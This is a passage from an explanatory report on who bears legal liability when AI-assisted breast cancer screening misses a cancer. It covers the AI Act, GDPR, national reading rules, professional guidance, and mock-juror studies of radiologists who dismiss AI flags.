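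A logged reading time of six seconds could also count against the radiologist in court, even though the log might be imprecise and triage is partly meant to allow short readings. The hospital might then have to explain why it had given one person a long list of exams with almost no cancers. Using a single reader would be fairly easy to defend after MASAI, where women in the AI arm had no more interval cancers than women in the control arm. It would be harder to defend if the programme had ignored the trial's conditions, for instance by letting a new radiologist read low-scoring exams alone.

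When AI is the second reader, the hospital has the fullest record. Much depends on where the AI put its mark. If it marked harmless tissue in the other breast, the flag is little help in judging whether the panel was careless. If it marked only the cancer, the hospital would want to show why the panel disagreed, for example because the area had looked the same for six years. The first reader's miss also remains relevant. If the AI had also passed the exam, there would have been no panel, and the woman's claim would concern one radiologist's reading and possibly a defect in the software.

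With a concurrent aid, the radiologist might well have recalled the woman if the AI had not been there. Experienced readers in the Nottingham experiment missed many cancers with AI that they had found without it. But nobody could prove that the AI had this effect on a particular exam unless the software had stored the radiologist's judgement from before the marks appeared. Gitau (2026), in *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?*, asks whether the clinician, the developer or the institution is responsible when a doctor accepts a wrong result too easily, and concludes that the AI Act does not settle this. Gitau's example is diagnosing blood cancer from bone marrow samples, but the same question applies to mammograms. The new Product Liability Directive helps the woman a little, because the manufacturer could not use the radiologist's error to reduce its own liability, but she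 would still have to show that a missing mark was a defect.

A safety net leaves a much clearer record. Radiologists in PRAIM rejected many warnings about women whose exams they had just called normal. If one of those women later developed a cancer in the marked area, her lawyer could show that the radiologist had received a specific warning and dismissed it. The warning gives the radiologist a second chance to find the cancer, but it also makes missing it harder to defend.

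If the AI cleared the exam and nobody read it, the woman may be in a weaker position even though the cancer was easy to see. A radiologist who missed it could have been negligent, but the programme can reply that it chose a suitable product, set a sensible cut-off, monitored the results, and misses no more cancers overall than it would with two readers. If all of that is true, it is difficult to say who was negligent. Her main route to compensation would then be product liability, where she would again have the problem of proving a defect. The Swedish and Danish insurance schemes might serve her better if they asked whether an experienced specialist would have seen the cancer, but they might not apply that test to an exam no specialist was meant to read.

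The EU's General Data Protection Regulation may also restrict leaving exams unread by a radiologist. It limits decisions that rely solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person, and it is stricter still when those decisions use health data. Sending a woman home with an undetected cancer arguably has such an effect, though one can also argue that a normal result merely leaves her situation unchanged. A programme that wanted to leave exams unread would face less legal risk with her explicit consent or a national law that allows it.

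Beger, Korchi and Agten (2026), in *Three Futures for the Diagnostic Radiologist*, expect radiologists to remain accountable for AI results in 2035, although they disagree about almost everything else, including how many radiologists there will be. Beger works for GE HealthCare, which sells imaging equipment. The three also ask what should happen when the AI makes an error that the radiologist who signs the report could not reasonably have noticed. If a radiologist had to sign for thousands of exams that nobody had opened, a woman would know whom to complain about, but the signature would not mean that anyone had checked her images.

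Article 14 of the AI Act requires oversight that suits the risk and the system's degree of autonomy. It does not require a radiologist to sign off each result, although some of the readers who commented on the three scenarios believed it did. It requires confirmation by two people only for certain systems that identify people remotely. If nobody opens an exam, however, it is hard to see who could override the AI "in any particular situation", so it is arguable whether monitoring the overall results is sufficient oversight.

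### National rules on who must read

National screening rules are often stricter than EU law about where AI can be used in the workflow. Vara's AI is certified as a second reader, but Germany's programme cannot use it to replace a physician unless the rules change, because they require two physicians to read every exam. If the woman's cancer had been missed there, either two physicians would have passed her exam or a consensus conference would have dismissed the concern. If the programme had dropped the second physician despite the rule, her lawyer would have a simple argument that it broke a rule meant to prevent such misses.

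The UK National Screening Committee, which advises ministers, has not recommended AI for routine use in breast screening. A review it commissioned in 2021 found that 34 of 36 AI systems were less accurate than a single radiologist, and that all were less accurate than two or more radiologists together. Those results are of little use for judging current products, and the committee is now cautious more because there is little British evidence from live screening, which the EDITH trial should provide. Until then, an NHS service that replaced a reader with AI outside approved research would struggle to show that it had followed accepted practice.

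The Nordic countries have left more room for local decisions. Swedish regions run their own screening, and several have introduced AI without waiting for a single national model. Denmark's Capital Region introduced AI triage for its own programme. Norway's national programme still has two radiologists read each exam and does not appear to have approved AI for routine use by early December 2026. These decisions about what a programme may do do not determine who pays if it misses a cancer.

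### What professional guidance adds

Courts and expert witnesses use guidelines to judge what a competent radiologist or programme would have done, although guidelines are not law. European guidance on replacing a reader with AI is currently conflicting.

The European Commission's guidelines suggest using AI to support double reading but not to replace it. Both recommendations are weak because the evidence is uncertain. The woman's lawyer could still cite them against a programme that used triage or replaced a reader. The programme could answer that a weak recommendation leaves room for local judgement, and that a randomised trial with two years of follow-up, MASAI, now supports triage. That answer seems persuasive for the kind of triage used in MASAI, but less so for reader replacement, which has no comparable trial.

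The European Society of Breast Imaging is more open to replacing a reader with AI. In its 2025 recommendations, Schiaffino and colleagues write that AI could at least partly replace one of the two readers, provided that programmes closely monitor recalls, biopsies and cancer detection. They rate the evidence as moderate. It consists mainly of MASAI's early results on detection and workload, ScreenTrustCAD, and the Hungarian study of AI as a third reader. None had reported long-term outcomes at the time, so the society does not make a strong recommendation and regards AI as optional.

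Schiaffino and colleagues make the radiologist responsible for the final interpretation unless the AI works alone. They do not say who is responsible in that case. They write that radiologists may always overrule the AI and need not mention it in the report, because there was no evidence that AI improved long-term outcomes. MASAI's final results weaken that reason only slightly, because they did not establish that interval cancers fell.

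The advice on reports saves radiologists from writing a justification for every harmless calcium deposit the AI marks. It could also weaken their position in a dispute, because the hospital's system may have stored the AI's flag, its location and the time, but not the radiologist's reasons for dismissing it. Gitau recommends that doctors explicitly document their acceptance of AI recommendations, and that software make disagreement easy. For screening, a short list of reasons might be enough, such as "unchanged since last exam", "old scar" or "nothing visible". Choosing one would take a few seconds and would help a programme find out which reasons tend to be wrong.

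### Mock jurors and the incentive to recall

*Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (Bernstein et al., 2025) tested how jurors might judge a radiologist who dismissed an AI flag. American adults read about a patient suing a radiologist for missing an abnormality, which was a brain bleed in one experiment and cancer in the other. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about the AI, then asked whether the radiologist had met the duty of care.

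When the radiologist had not used AI, about 56% sided with the patient who had the brain bleed and 65% with the patient who had cancer. When the AI had flagged the abnormality and the radiologist had not, the figures rose to 73% and 79%. When the AI had also missed it, the figures were 50% and 64%, only slightly lower than without AI. Disagreement from the AI therefore hurt the radiologist's defence much more than agreement helped it.

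If radiologists expect courts to react like this, they have a reason to recall every woman the AI flags, because dismissing a flag on a cancer could lead to a lawsuit, whereas an unnecessary recall rarely does. The burden would fall on healthy women and the clinics that examine them. In Stockholm, recalling everyone whom only the AI had flagged would have raised the recall rate from about 2.5% to 5.7%, and nearly all of the additional women recalled would have been healthy.

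But panels there recalled fewer than 5% of the women in this group. London panels also dismissed most AI flags, though in an experiment with no patients at risk. Fear of liability evidently did not dominate the panels' decisions. This is compatible with the findings of Bernstein and colleagues, who measured how outsiders judge a radiologist after the event rather than how radiologists behave.

The incentive is probably weaker in Europe, where judges usually decide negligence claims with help from expert witnesses, and a radiologist employed by a public hospital seldom has to pay personally. Swedish patients can receive compensation without accusing anyone. A panel usually decides what to do about an AI-only flag, so no single doctor has to defend the decision. A radiologist who reads alone with AI marks on the screen, or who rejects a safety-net warning, is closer to the situation in the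 experiments. The Stockholm study ended in 2022, when few people had heard of a cancer that AI had flagged and doctors had dismissed, so habits could change after the first well-publicised court case.

Information about false flags could reduce the pressure. When Bernstein and colleagues told participants how often the AI's flags were wrong, support for the patient with the brain bleed fell from 73% to 49%. For the patient with cancer it fell only from 79% to 73%, so the information may help less in screening cases. Even so, a hospital should be able to tell a court how many flags its panels had considered that year and how many had turned out to be cancer. A judge who knows how rarely such flags lead to a cancer diagnosis can see the dismissed flag much as the panel did, as one of many that looked the same.
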